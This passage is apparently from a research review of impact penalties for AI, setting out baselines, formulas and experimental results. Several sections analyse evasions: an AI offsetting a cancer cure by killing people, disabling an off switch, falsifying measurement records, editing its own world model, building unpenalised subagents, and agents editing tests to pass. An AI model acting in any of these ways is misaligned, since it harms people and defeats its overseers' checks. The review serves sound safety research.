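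Shah rejected the stronger claim that designers must build in all of human values. An AI could behave like a well-meaning personal assistant, who needs to know something about the employer's wishes but not the answer to every exotic moral question. Elsewhere in the discussion, Armstrong asked what an AI should do if its actions would decide which of two new AI designs people used, when both would lead to unfamiliar situations. Shah said the AI should explain the two possibilities and ask people which they wanted. If their answer depended on the order of the questions, it could ask them how they wanted to be asked.

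Armstrong thought a powerful AI would need to know almost everything about human preferences just to make a cup of tea without unacceptable side effects. Another participant answered by comparing two instructions that Alice might give her assistant. She could ask for help but insist that the assistant avoid anything she would find catastrophic and do nothing when in doubt. Or she could ask the assistant to turn all her preferences into a formula and then maximise it. The first job seems manageable, but the second is much harder, and a small mistake in the formula could be disastrous. For Armstrong, the key question then became whether an AI could have so little impact that it never moves the world to a state where people's preferences are unclear.

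Shah seems right that a penalty can depend on values without depending on all of them. An AI doesn't need a view on every moral dilemma to rank extinction above a shift in the Earth's orbit. But an AI could know that people care more about their lives than about orbits and still minimise displaced mass, because that is what its score measures. Designers would have to connect the penalty to this knowledge, perhaps by learning from people what to leave alone.

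Turner's list included a reason to be wary of relying on knowledge of values. Impact penalties are most useful if the attempt to give an AI the right values fails. If the penalty relies on the same knowledge of values, one mistake could spoil both. This is a good reason to use as little information about values as possible, but it doesn't show that a penalty can work without any.

### Whether low impact is a simpler idea

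Yudkowsky hoped that an impact penalty would not need a full list of bad effects, which would be complicated because what counts as bad depends on many details of human values. He thought "have fewer side effects" might have a simpler core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training, but acknowledged that nobody had yet found a compact way to state it.

His own examples show the difficulty. If an AI paints every car pink, people will notice that their cars are pink, and nobody wants the AI to prevent that. But if the paint consists of tiny machines that copy themselves, they may keep doing so after the cars are painted. Both effects follow from completing the task, so a penalty that ignored such effects would allow the machines to spread, while one that counted them all would give the AI a reason to stop people from noticing that their cars are pink.

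Yudkowsky considered a rule that would permit the usual consequences of a task, without asking which effects are bad. If the task is to paint cars pink, the rule would permit people noticing, because almost any way of painting the cars leads to that. It would not permit releasing machines that copy themselves, because only a few ways do that. But if the task is to shut down a nuclear power station, people want the AI to be unusually careful about radiation, even if a typical shutdown would release some. The rule would count that extra care as a side effect.

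He also described a more modest use for an impact measure if the distinction turns out to depend on values. The AI could list the large effects of its plan in order of size and ask its operators about them. The measure would then only have to bring the important effects to the attention of people, who would judge them. It would still have to rank effects roughly as people do, or it would put a change of orbit at the top of the list and the death of everyone near the bottom.

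Naiff and Goel accept that a measure of impact has to reflect what matters to people, but they expect this to be easier to learn than values as a whole. An AI that stays within a low-impact limit needs an accurate measure mainly for small impacts. For larger ones, the measure only has to be good enough to steer the AI back. Overestimating impact is also fairly safe, because the AI will do less than it could but is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

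People may also agree about impact more than they agree about what is good. Gandhi and Hitler, for example, would have agreed that the invasion of Poland had a large impact, but not that it was good. This agreement doesn't make the measure neutral, because both men would have described the invasion in terms of armies, borders and deaths, which matter to nearly all human beings, rather than the mass of the tanks. The example suggests that people share enough of their values to agree on many large impacts.

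Where people disagree, Naiff and Goel suggest a cautious rule: an act has a high impact if it has a high impact according to anyone. For two people, A and B, the combined measure is

d = max(d_A, d_B)

This works for two people, but it could paralyse an AI that has to consider everyone. If one person in a million thinks a harmless act is momentous, that is about 8,000 people worldwide, and the rule gives the act a high impact. Ignoring the most extreme 0.1% of ratings would let the AI act again, but it would also let the AI drain the only well in a village of a thousand people if nobody outside the village thought this was important.

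## Holding protected variables steady by harmful means

An impact penalty can fail even if the designers list exactly the variables that matter and weight them as people would. The AI loses points only when those variables leave their baseline values, and some ways of keeping them there are worse than letting them change. The AI might cancel out the benefits of its own work, stop people from changing things, or falsify the readings used to calculate the penalty.

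### Curing cancer without changing the death rate

Yudkowsky describes an AI that cures cancer and then acts to keep the world's death rate where it was. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 10 million of them from cancer. Suppose the AI earns 1 point for a cure that prevents all 10 million cancer deaths. It loses 0.05 points for every million deaths a year above or below the baseline, which is the number there would have been if the AI had never acted. Doing nothing scores 0, curing cancer scores 0.5, and curing cancer and then killing 10 million people a year scores 1.

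This is offsetting, and adjusting the penalty weight can't prevent it, because the killings raise the score at any weight above zero. If the weight is above 0.1, the cure alone scores less than doing nothing, so the AI will provide the cure only if it also kills people.

The designers could penalise only increases in deaths. That removes the reason to kill, but it relies on a judgement that fewer deaths are better. A cure also changes hospital incomes and the size of the world's population, and it is much less clear which direction of change to penalise for those. As with the recalled delivery machines, the rule would also allow later harm. After preventing 10 million deaths a year, the AI could cause up to 10 million others without penalty.

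*Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* lists as one requirement that a method must not prevent every high-impact side effect, because some situations may need one. The lower death rate is one such effect. The AI earns no points for it, but it is the reason people wanted the cure.

### The vase, the sushi and the box

Krakovna and colleagues produced offsetting and interference in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds where an AI moves from square to square. The AI learned by trial and error over 10,000 runs. For each kind of penalty, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that worked best, so a poorly chosen weight is unlikely to explain the failures. They scored the results from 0 for the harmful behaviour to 1 for the intended one.

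They combined the three baselines with three distance measures. Unreachability measures how hard it is to get from the actual state to the baseline state. Relative reachability penalises the AI for making states harder to reach than they would have been under the baseline. Attainable utility preservation penalises it for changing how well it could pursue other goals.

A conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The AI earns 50 points for taking the vase off and loses none for moving. Without an impact penalty, it scored 0.98. With a relative reachability penalty and a baseline in which the AI does nothing from the start, it took the vase off, collected the points and put the vase back on the belt, which scored 0. The vase would have broken without the AI, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the AI keeps losing points until it returns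 the vase. *Worrying about the Vase* quotes an early explanation by Victoria Krakovna, the lead researcher, who pointed out that such a penalty penalizes saving a vase as much as breaking one.

The belt now carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it at the end. The AI earns 50 points for reaching a certain square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With a starting-state baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation led the AI to take the sushi away, because it loses points if the person eats the sushi and nobody can return to a state in which the dish exists. With either inaction baseline, the AI left the sushi alone, because the person would have eaten it even if the AI had done nothing.

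A box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it gets stuck, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the AI can still move it back. When the penalty used unreachability, the AI pushed the box into the corner under every baseline. The longer route is also strictly irreversible, because the AI ends up on the other side of the box after moving it back, so both routes get the maximum penalty. The other two measures depend on how many possibilities the AI has closed off, and with them it took the longer route.

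The table covers two of the measures, in the versions where a state counts as less reachable the more steps it takes to get there. Harmful behaviour is in bold.

| World and measure | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase, unreachability | Saves the vase | **Puts it back** | Saves the vase |
| Vase, relative reachability | Saves the vase | **Puts it back** | Saves the vase |
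| Sushi, unreachability | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the sushi |
| Sushi, relative reachability | **Takes the sushi** | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the sushi |
| Box, unreachability | **Uses the corner** | **Uses the corner** | **Uses the corner** |
| Box, relative reachability | Pushes it right | Pushes it right | Pushes it right |

One of the good results, from unreachability with a starting-state baseline, is accidental. In the sushi world, the AI can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect its choices.

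The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting because the AI is penalised for each change once, when it makes the change, and can't reduce the penalty later. Another version of relative reachability also worked in the vase world with the baseline of inaction from the start. It measured only whether the AI could reach a state, however long that took, and penalised only losses of reachability. The AI could always put the vase back, so taking it off the belt made no state unreachable and created no penalty to offset.

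But penalising only losses caused a problem in a fourth world, where the AI could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. With a baseline of inaction from the start, the AI disabled the switch if the relative reachability penalty counted only losses, and left it alone if the penalty also counted gains. This is presumably because disabling the switch gives the AI more options than doing nothing would have, and a penalty on losses doesn't count that gain.

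Interference came back when the researchers tried a different safeguard. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposed rewarding an AI for remaining able to do tasks that people might give it later. Such an AI might stop the diner from eating the sushi in case a later task needs it. The researchers therefore added a default course of action, such as doing nothing, and ignored any future task that would have become impossible under that default.

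A default of this kind protects only what people would have done without the AI, which excludes their reactions to it. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that alters its programmers' minds so that they do whatever they would have done if it had stayed idle. Leaving reactions out of the penalty removes the incentive to do this, but it gives the AI an incentive to act through people, a problem raised in the discussion of *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*.

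### When an AI should undo its own effects

An AI that opens the front door to go to the shop should close it on the way out, and this is also offsetting. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), points out in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that the stepwise baseline removes the reason to close the door along with the reason to break the vase, because once the door is open, the baseline includes an open door.

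In the post's second, more serious example, a self-driving car accelerates along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. When the car accelerates, the AI predicts that it will hit the pedestrian if the AI does nothing more. The AI receives the penalty for that immediately, whether or not it brakes later. At the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome and adds nothing to the penalty, while braking would probably add something. If the baseline were instead inaction from the start, in which the car never moves, the AI would have a reason to brake.

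Krakovna and colleagues describe another weakness of the stepwise baseline. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash at the next bend. An AI driver would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. In the comments on Krakovna's post, Turner suggested training a simple policy that behaves normally and using it as the baseline instead of doing nothing.

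The post favors a baseline of inaction from the start and relies on the task goal to prevent harmful offsetting. If the AI earns a point for every step at which the vase is intact, it loses points by putting the vase back where it will break. Where such a reward is impractical, the designers can restart the baseline each time the AI earns a reward. After the AI is rewarded for saving the vase, doing nothing means leaving it where it is. Restarting the baseline works only if the AI is rewarded for completing the task and not for partial progress.

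Neither solution is enough for the cancer example. An AI that earns points for each year cancer stays cured can keep the cure and still restore the old death rate by causing other deaths. Restarting the baseline when the cure is ready would make the lower death rate part of the baseline, but the post also requires a forecast of delayed effects at each restart, to stop the AI from setting up harm in advance. That forecast would show 10 million fewer deaths a year than the old baseline, and the AI could avoid the penalty by arranging other deaths before it released the cure.

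Naiff and Goel separate good offsetting from bad mainly by how much time has passed. They want a robot to close a door it has just opened, but they consider it dangerous to reverse a change made long ago, because people may have made decisions that depend on it. As a compromise, they propose an AI that chooses a plan for a fixed period and compares it with staying idle for that period. This gives the AI a reason to clean up after itself within the period, but no reason to undo older changes. But it can still offset harmfully within the period, and it ignores effects that appear afterwards.

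People will sometimes want an AI to prepare to undo its work. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI painting cars with self-copying machines should give every machine a quiet self-destruct button. Then, if somebody stopped the job halfway, the half-finished job and the clean-up would together have little impact.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on nanotechnology

In the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Yudkowsky predicted that an AI with a coarse-grained penalty would end up using vast numbers of tiny machines ("massive-scale nanotech") to offset the chaotic effects of its own actions and force the world back towards the path it would have taken without the AI. Weighting the variables differently would not help. He thought that giving an AI a huge penalty to minimise over the whole world was an obvious way to build something that would exert a great deal of power.

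Christiano replied that the AI can always do nothing, so a bounded goal limits the penalty the AI will accept. If the task score is between 0 and 1, the designers need a penalty that is reliably at least 1 for massive nanotechnology but small enough for some useful plan to have a positive score after the penalty.

Suppose a plan would earn 1 point but disturb the weather, which carries a penalty of 50. The AI could cancel the disturbance with nanotechnology, which carries a penalty of 2. That would raise the plan's score from −49 to −1, but doing nothing scores 0, so the AI does nothing. A huge penalty therefore doesn't push an AI into a huge intervention if its goal is bounded and it can avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

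Another participant doubted that staying idle was neutral, since developers who get no answer from an AI will probably build a different one. Armstrong's design deals with this because its baseline is a world in which chance has erased the AI's output. If the AI deliberately outputs nothing, people see the same blank result and react the same way, so there is no difference to penalise.

Christiano's reply still depends on the penalty for nanotechnology being high. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the machines exist to return every listed variable to its baseline value. If they succeed, and no listed variable measures the machines themselves, the final measurements will be close to the baseline and the penalty will be close to zero. Armstrong's proposal to count the largest deviation at any moment would penalize the initial spread of the machines only if it changed a listed variable.

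The limit also applies only to the penalty the AI expects when it chooses its plan, so the ability to offset can make a risky plan attractive. Suppose the disturbance in the weather has a 3% chance of happening. Without nanotechnology, the expected penalty is 1.5, and the AI stays idle. If it can cancel the disturbance at a penalty of 2, the expected penalty falls to 0.06, and it goes ahead with an expected score of 0.94. If the disturbance then happens, the AI has to release the machines, because with a baseline of inaction from the start, doing nothing at that point would leave it with a penalty of 50.

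Yudkowsky's story in the thread has a similar structure. Somebody asks an AI a mathematical question, reads the answer and sneezes, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane. Yudkowsky also suggested a version in which the answer leads a researcher to end a relationship and the AI does everything it can to reunite the couple. Christiano's argument that chaotic effects leave the AI's forecasts unchanged is a good answer to the hurricane story but a weaker one to the break-up, which an AI might well foresee. The AI can stay silent if it foresees the break-up before it answers, but it can't take the answer back if it finds out afterwards.

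Christiano gave the example of an AI in an insulated box, with a penalty that counts only what happens outside during the next hour. After half an hour, the operators destroy everything in the box except the answer, which they read once the hour is over. Yudkowsky asked what the impact measure contributed, given that the AI cared only about the next hour, could output only a few bits and would not survive. Christiano agreed that this was just a formal version of "stay in the box". He had wanted to show that butterfly effects did not defeat such a scheme, and he doubted that Armstrong's more ambitious version was possible. Even in the box, the AI might choose a harmful answer or send out helpers that waited an hour before taking over the world.

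### Counting only the final state

Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, proposed a penalty whose total depends only on the AI's final impact on its environment. If d_t is the distance from the baseline after t steps, the penalty for the next step, in Naiff and Goel's version of the formula, is

γd_{t+1} − d_t

The discount factor γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards and penalties count for less. If γ is 1, the penalty for a step is the change in distance from the baseline. The AI loses points as it moves away and regains them as it returns. Suppose the distance starts at 0 and is then 3, 3, 1 and 1. The penalties are 3, 0, −2 and 0, which add up to 1, the final distance. An AI penalized for its full distance at every step would lose 8 points.

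The penalty works with learning algorithms that have no model of their environment, and in Griffin and colleagues' gridworlds it prevented side effects while letting the AI complete its tasks. It also works in the front door example, because the AI gets its points back when it closes the door. But if the baseline is inaction from the start, the AI also gets its points back when it returns the rescued vase to the belt.

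The penalty doesn't count harm along the way unless the harm changes the final value of a protected variable. If an AI cuts off a town's electricity for a day to finish its task and then restores it, the supply is back at its baseline value and the AI incurs no penalty for the outage. Any deaths would still count at the end if deaths are a protected variable, but a day of fear and cold might not. The designers could protect running totals, such as the number of hours each household has spent without power, because the AI can't bring those back down, but they would have to think of each one in advance.

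A commenter on the 2013 post *Reduced impact AI: no back channels* described the extreme case. If the penalty is based on the state of the world fifty years from now, a sufficiently advanced AI could "run amok for 49 years" and spend the last year putting everything back. The commenter suggested a second check at sixty years to catch anything the AI had hidden from the first. That might reveal long-term plans, but if the AI had cleaned up well enough, neither check would detect what happened during the first 49 years.

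With γ below 1, the total penalty after T steps is γ^T times the final distance, so it also shrinks the longer the process runs. If γ is 0.99 and the AI can make the process last 500 steps, the penalty falls below 1% of the final distance. An AI that collects its reward early would therefore gain by delaying the end, so the designers should fix the end date themselves.

### Falsifying the measurements

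Changing the record of a variable may be much easier than restoring the variable itself. Suppose the penalty on the number of delivery machines is based on an official register. An AI that deploys 2,000 extra machines loses 1 point, but if it also deletes 2,000 entries from the register, it loses nothing. If the designers added other sources, such as insurance records and traffic cameras, the AI would have to falsify all of them consistently.

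One participant in the 2012 discussion tried to estimate how long such a network of constraints would last against an opponent three standard deviations more intelligent than the group of people who designed it. The participant guessed that each attempt to get around the network would take a few days and have a 1% chance of success, so the opponent would probably succeed within a year. At three days per attempt, the chance of success within a year is about 70%. These numbers are only guesses, but they show that a low success rate per attempt gives little protection against an opponent who can keep trying.

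Using the AI's own forecasts avoids relying on the register, but Naiff and Goel warn that an AI could alter its model of the world so that it "believes" it is having little impact. They think the AI would have an even stronger incentive to do this than to tamper with a reward signal, because the false belief would also free it to pursue its goals in the real world. In 2023 they found little research on this problem in connection with low-impact AI.

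Whether the incentive exists depends on which model the AI uses to judge its plans. Suppose it considers editing its model so that vans no longer count, then seizing every van in the country. If it judges the whole plan with its current model, it predicts a penalty for seizing the vans. If it instead tries to predict the penalty that the edited model will calculate, it expects no penalty. Training could produce either kind of AI, because both behave the same way until they can tamper with their models.

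*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do favours for one another, some of which harm a team that isn't present. It compared a penalty with better information about side effects. The penalty applied directly to harmful favours rather than to a general measure of change. It reduced the rate of harm among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount.

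The researchers also tried an automatic check that alerted agents to errors their earlier work had caused. One version listed all the files from the last round if anything had gone wrong, and another identified the exact code responsible. The results suggest that this feedback can help agents keep granting favours in safer ways. However, agents that can edit the code may also be able to edit the tests, which would make the check unreliable.

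## Penalising changed abilities instead of changed variables

Some researchers have tried to do without a list of variables and to measure an AI's impact by its effect on goals. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed an early test of this kind alongside twenty billion questions. It takes a large set 𝒰 of different goals and asks how much the AI's being on matters to any of them:

R = max over u′ in 𝒰 and S ⊂ ℱ of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

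Here u′ is one of the goals and E is its expected score. As before, X means that the AI runs and ¬X that it doesn't. S is any collection of facts from ℱ, a large set of facts that could be true whether or not the AI runs.

Taking facts as given makes the test stricter. In the earlier example, the AI connects the power grids of 1,000 towns, and the expected number of blackouts is 100 with or without it, so a goal of having few blackouts seems unaffected. But if S is the fact that one particular town has lost power, the expected number given S is 1,000 with the AI on and about 101 with it off, so R is large.

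Someone still has to choose the goals. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI, or another superintelligence, could pick a set likely to include whatever people care about. The designers would add a variety of other goals in case that set has gaps, and leave out any goal that directly concerns whether the AI is on.

Turner made a more radical proposal in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, writing that "impact isn't about a list of variables". He started from the idea that a bad impact reduces people's ability to achieve their goals. Removing the word "bad" gives a definition of impact as any change in the ability to achieve goals. Painting one car pink leaves nearly every other project as feasible as before, whereas filling the universe with pink cars uses up the resources for everything else. Gains in ability also count as impact, because an AI that becomes better able to achieve almost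 any goal has gained power.

Armstrong and Levinstein's test concerns how well each goal will be achieved, while Turner's concerns how well the AI could do if it switched to that goal. Turner uses the AI's own abilities as a stand-in for people's abilities, which are harder to define.

### Two formulas and one robot

Relative reachability, the measure from Krakovna and colleagues, starts from the reachability of a state y from a state x:

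Reach(x, y) = max over policies of E(γᴺ)

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps the AI needs to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor up to 1. If γ is 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81. A state that the AI can never reach has a reachability of 0. The impact is the average loss over all states:

R = (1/n) Σₛ max(Reach(b, s) − Reach(c, s), 0)

The current state is c, the baseline state is b, and n is the number of states s. The max means that gains in reachability don't count.

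Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with m auxiliary goals:

R = (1/m) Σᵢ |Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(c)|

Vᵢ(x) is the highest total score the AI could collect on goal i if it started from state x and pursued only that goal, with later points discounted by γ. This formula counts gains as well as losses.

Suppose a robot is in the hall and a vase stands in the doorway to the kitchen. The robot's description of the world records only which room it is in and whether the vase is intact, so there are four states. In one step it can wait, walk carefully to the other room, or walk there carelessly and break the vase. In the baseline it waits in the hall. With γ at 0.9, the reachabilities are:

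| State to reach | From the baseline | After a careful walk | After a careless walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, vase intact | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Kitchen, vase intact | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Hall, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Kitchen, vase broken | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |

The careful walk loses 0.1 on the first state and 0.09 on the last, so R is 0.19/4, or about 0.05. The careless walk loses 1 and 0.9 on the two states with an intact vase, so R is about 0.48, ten times as much.

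In this example, attainable utility preservation uses three auxiliary goals. Each gives one point for every step in which its condition holds, so a condition that holds forever is worth 10 points.

| Auxiliary goal | From the baseline | After a careful walk | After a careless walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vase is intact | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The robot is in the hall | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| The robot is in the kitchen | 9 | 10 | 10 |
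| **R** | 0 | 0.67 | 4 |

Both measures rank the careless walk as the larger change, although nobody told the robot that breaking vases is bad. Krakovna and colleagues point out that attainable utility preservation includes relative reachability as a special case if each state has its own auxiliary goal, which rewards the AI for reaching that state once. The remaining difference is whether gains in ability count towards the penalty as well as losses.

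### Random goals

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) created each auxiliary goal by giving every state in a small gridworld a random score between 0 and 1. They normally used 30 of these goals, but five were enough to prevent side effects.

The example of the robot and the vase shows why so few random goals can be enough. Under a random goal, each of the four states is equally likely to score highest, so half the time the highest-scoring state has an intact vase. Breaking the vase makes that state unreachable. With five random goals, the chance that the highest-scoring state has a broken vase under all five is 1 in 32.

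Turner and colleagues also divide the penalty by the total that the AI could achieve on the auxiliary goals if it did nothing. This makes the penalty independent of the goals' units and the penalty weight easier to interpret. Reaching the target square earned 1 point but ended the run, after which the AI could achieve nothing on any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty for reaching the square therefore equalled the weight, so with a weight above 1 the AI never finished its task.

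Counting gains is meant to stop an AI from disabling its off switch, but a comparison over one step isn't enough. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a point for each step the AI stays on, and γ is 0.996. Staying on forever is worth 250 points. If the AI disables the switch now, it secures all 250. If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so its attainable score is 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1 instead of 250. The simplest version of the method failed for this reason. A version that looked ahead over nine steps, with the AI doing nothing after the first, did not disable the switch and passed all five of the researchers' tests.

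Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, those for the off switch and offsetting. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The results therefore support those two design choices more than they support using goals instead of states.

### SafeLife

Gridworlds of this kind have a few dozen states. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* that both measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. Their test environment, SafeLife, has billions of states and builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. In a world with a billion states, exact relative reachability would require a value for each of 10¹⁸ pairs of states. Attainable utility preservation needs only one learned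 value function for each auxiliary goal.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested penalising changes in the AI's abilities on four SafeLife tasks. The AI earned reward for building grey patterns in marked places in three of the tasks, and for removing red cells in the fourth. The levels also contained green patterns, which had no effect on the reward. The side-effect score measured how much the final arrangement of green cells differed from what it would have been without the AI. Disturbing one green pattern typically added 4 to the score.

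The researchers used a program to generate a single auxiliary goal. The AI first moved at random for 100,000 steps and recorded the window of 25 by 25 cells that it could see. The researchers then used these images to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild the original from the compressed version. This one compressed each image to a single number, which became the score on the auxiliary goal, though nobody had decided what the number should represent. The AI spent a million steps learning how high it could raise the number from different situations, and then 3.9 million steps learning the real task with the penalty in place.

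The table compares it with an AI that used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty. The last column describes a third AI, which had a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state.

| Task | Side effects relative to no penalty | Reward relative to no penalty | Simple penalty on changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward |
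| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns near sources of new cells | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward |

The simple penalty limited side effects well in the first three tasks because little changed unless the AI changed it. In the fourth, cells kept appearing at random, and the AI with the simple penalty wandered erratically. That AI also lost points for moving a crate, even though it could put the crate back. Attainable utility preservation hardly penalised the move, because an AI that can put the crate back has much the same options as before.

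Turner and colleagues were surprised that four or eight auxiliary goals gave no clear improvement over one. They suspect that destroying patterns reduces what an AI can achieve on a wide range of goals, so that measuring almost any one of them will detect the damage. Replacing the autoencoder with a random formula gave this idea weaker support, since the formula worked well on the fourth task but reduced side effects only slightly on the others. The penalty's weight still had to be chosen carefully, because the AI became more cautious at five times the usual value and stopped moving at higher values.

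These are good results for a method that received no information about green cells. However, the AI was mostly tested on the levels it had trained on, and it could do serious damage while it was still learning.

### Where the choice of variables returns

The AI's view of the SafeLife grid included green cells, although the designers never put them on a list of things to protect. If the view had left them out, the autoencoder could not have encoded them, and the auxiliary goal could have depended on them only through their effects on other cells.

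Relative reachability depends even more directly on how the designers describe the world, because it averages over states. If γ is 1, a state counts as fully reachable as long as the robot can ever get there. Breaking the vase then makes two of the robot's four states unreachable, so R is 0.5. If the description also records how the broken pieces lie on the floor, with 99 possible arrangements that the robot can push into one another, there are 200 states, two with an intact vase and 198 with a broken one. Breaking the vase still makes only two states unreachable, so R falls to 0.01, a fiftieth of its earlier value, even though the damage is the same.

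Krakovna and colleagues suggest computing the measure over a set of representative states and giving some states more weight, perhaps with weights learned from people. Either change could fix the problem in the example, but someone would have to choose the representative states or supply the judgements behind the weights.

Turner objected to relative reachability partly because of this dependence. He claimed that his measure works under any description of the world, because its goals concern what the AI does and observes. The theoretical version of the measure in *Towards a New Impact Measure* uses every goal that a computer program could express. Turner proved that an AI can't change how well it could achieve its task goal without also changing how well it could achieve at least one other goal. If so, every plan that improves on doing nothing incurs some penalty.

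That answers the objection that a finite list leaves gaps, but only if the penalty uses the complete set of goals. With 30 goals, or one, the affected goal may not be included. Turner accepted that no real application could use every goal. He wrote that AIs in the near future would need goals connected with whatever they should be careful about, and guessed that goals loosely related to cleaning and stacking pallets would make a factory robot move around carefully. The designers wouldn't have to list every possible accident, but they would still have to think of relevant goals, such as cleaning.

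Without the goal about the vase, the other two goals in the example of the robot in the hall each change by 1 point whether the robot walks carefully or carelessly. R is therefore 1 in both cases, and breaking the vase adds nothing to R.

For more advanced AIs, Turner expected a random set of goals to be enough, because power helps with almost any goal. He even suggested using the AI's own task goal as the only auxiliary goal, which would remove the list completely. But if the robot's task is to be in the kitchen, R is again 1 for both walks. Such a penalty might keep an AI from seizing power and still let it break every vase in the house.

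Neither measure detects changes that the AI's description of the world leaves out. Suppose the robot walks carefully to the kitchen but scrapes the wall and cracks a gas pipe. Its description doesn't include gas, so the robot records the same state as after a harmless walk. Relative reachability still gives about 0.05 and attainable utility preservation still gives 0.67. Adding auxiliary goals can't help, because no goal defined over the robot's four states can distinguish a flat full of gas from a safe one.

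A penalty on changed abilities does have an advantage once the AI knows about gas. If it foresees an explosion that would destroy it, its attainable score falls on nearly every goal, including goals unrelated to gas. But a slow leak that harms only the resident would leave the robot able to guard the vase and walk between the rooms as well as ever, so its own abilities would be a poor stand-in for the resident's.

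An AI could also exploit the penalty's dependence on observations. Turner listed several ways to get around his penalty, including a device that works out which goal the AI is pursuing and feeds it suitable observations. The device would hold the AI's attainable scores on the auxiliary goals steady while the AI pursued its task without restraint. He proposed also penalising any action that doesn't bring the AI closer to its task goal than doing nothing would. He admitted that this might be too strict, and that a plan made of large, complex actions could pass the check and still contain such a trick.

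### Power held by a second system

Armstrong found a more general loophole, which he describes in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. Attainable utility preservation limits what the AI itself could do. If the AI builds a subagent that it doesn't fully control, the subagent's power may not count towards that limit.

For example, suppose the auxiliary goal is to hold as much money as possible, and the AI could currently collect 100 coins. Taking over a bank would raise this to a million and bring a large penalty. The AI instead builds a second system that takes over the bank, spends the money on the AI's task and never gives the AI any of it. The AI could still collect only 100 coins, so its attainable score hasn't changed.

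With a stepwise baseline, the AI can remove even the restriction on handing over money. The AI calculates the penalty by considering what would happen if it pursued the auxiliary goal, so it can program the subagent to leave the AI's prospects unchanged while the AI pursues that goal, and to act without restriction otherwise. Since the AI never actually pursues the auxiliary goal, the subagent is free to act. The AI then does nothing from then on, which carries no penalty under this baseline.

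An AI doesn't strictly need a subagent to evade a penalty on changed abilities. Armstrong writes that it can do so "by adding restrictions to its own future actions". In one of his examples, a robot has to pass a button without becoming more able to press it. If the robot first disables its ability to turn, it can walk straight past, because it is never able to turn aside and press the button.

The loophole is narrower when the baseline is inaction from the start. The subagent may then become powerful, but it can't use that power in ways that change the AI's own prospects. Armstrong describes this as a step back from attainable utility preservation to twenty billion questions, since a rule against gaining the ability to change something becomes a rule against changing it. The AI is also still penalised for losing abilities, for example if it gives its only pair of legs to an independent subagent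 and can no longer reach the button. Armstrong therefore thought that subagents undermine attainable utility preservation, which tries to limit power, much more than relative reachability, which tries to keep options open.

Penalties on the state of the world don't depend on who acts, so they can cover a subagent's actions as well as the AI's own. Armstrong explains in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that this protection requires a baseline of inaction from the start. With a simple stepwise baseline, the AI compares its next action with a world that already contains the subagent, so whatever the subagent does later counts as normal. Even the "twenty billion questions" penalty then fails. Forecasting what will happen while the AI stays idle partly fixes this, because the subagent's future actions then count when the AI switches it on.

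In the comments on Armstrong's longer post, one reader concluded that simple formulas can't distinguish subagents from people, and that a robust measure would have to include details about the environment and who is responsible for what. Turner disagreed, replying that simple measures had already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was a "red herring" in measuring impact. The SafeLife results support his first point, but they don't test the loophole, because the AIs there had no realistic way to build a capable assistant. Turner's earlier proposal to penalise actions that don't advance the task might help more. Programming a subagent to withhold money from the AI doesn't advance the task, so a sufficiently fine-grained check might catch it.

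### Calibrating the penalty with overseers

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which Overman and Bayati published in May 2026, keeps the form of Turner's penalty but replaces the value functions. The AI proposes several actions, and a group of overseers gives each one a score. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a simple safety check or anything else that produces a number. The overseers also score a cautious baseline action, a₀, such as doing nothing. The penalty for an action a is the total difference:

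Δ(a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

Here qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The AI takes the action with the highest value of U(a) − μΔ(a), where U(a) is its own rating of the action and μ is the penalty weight.

The weight changes after every action. Somebody chooses a target rate of harm, α, and observes the harm ℓ that the action caused, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new weight is

μ + η(ℓ − α)

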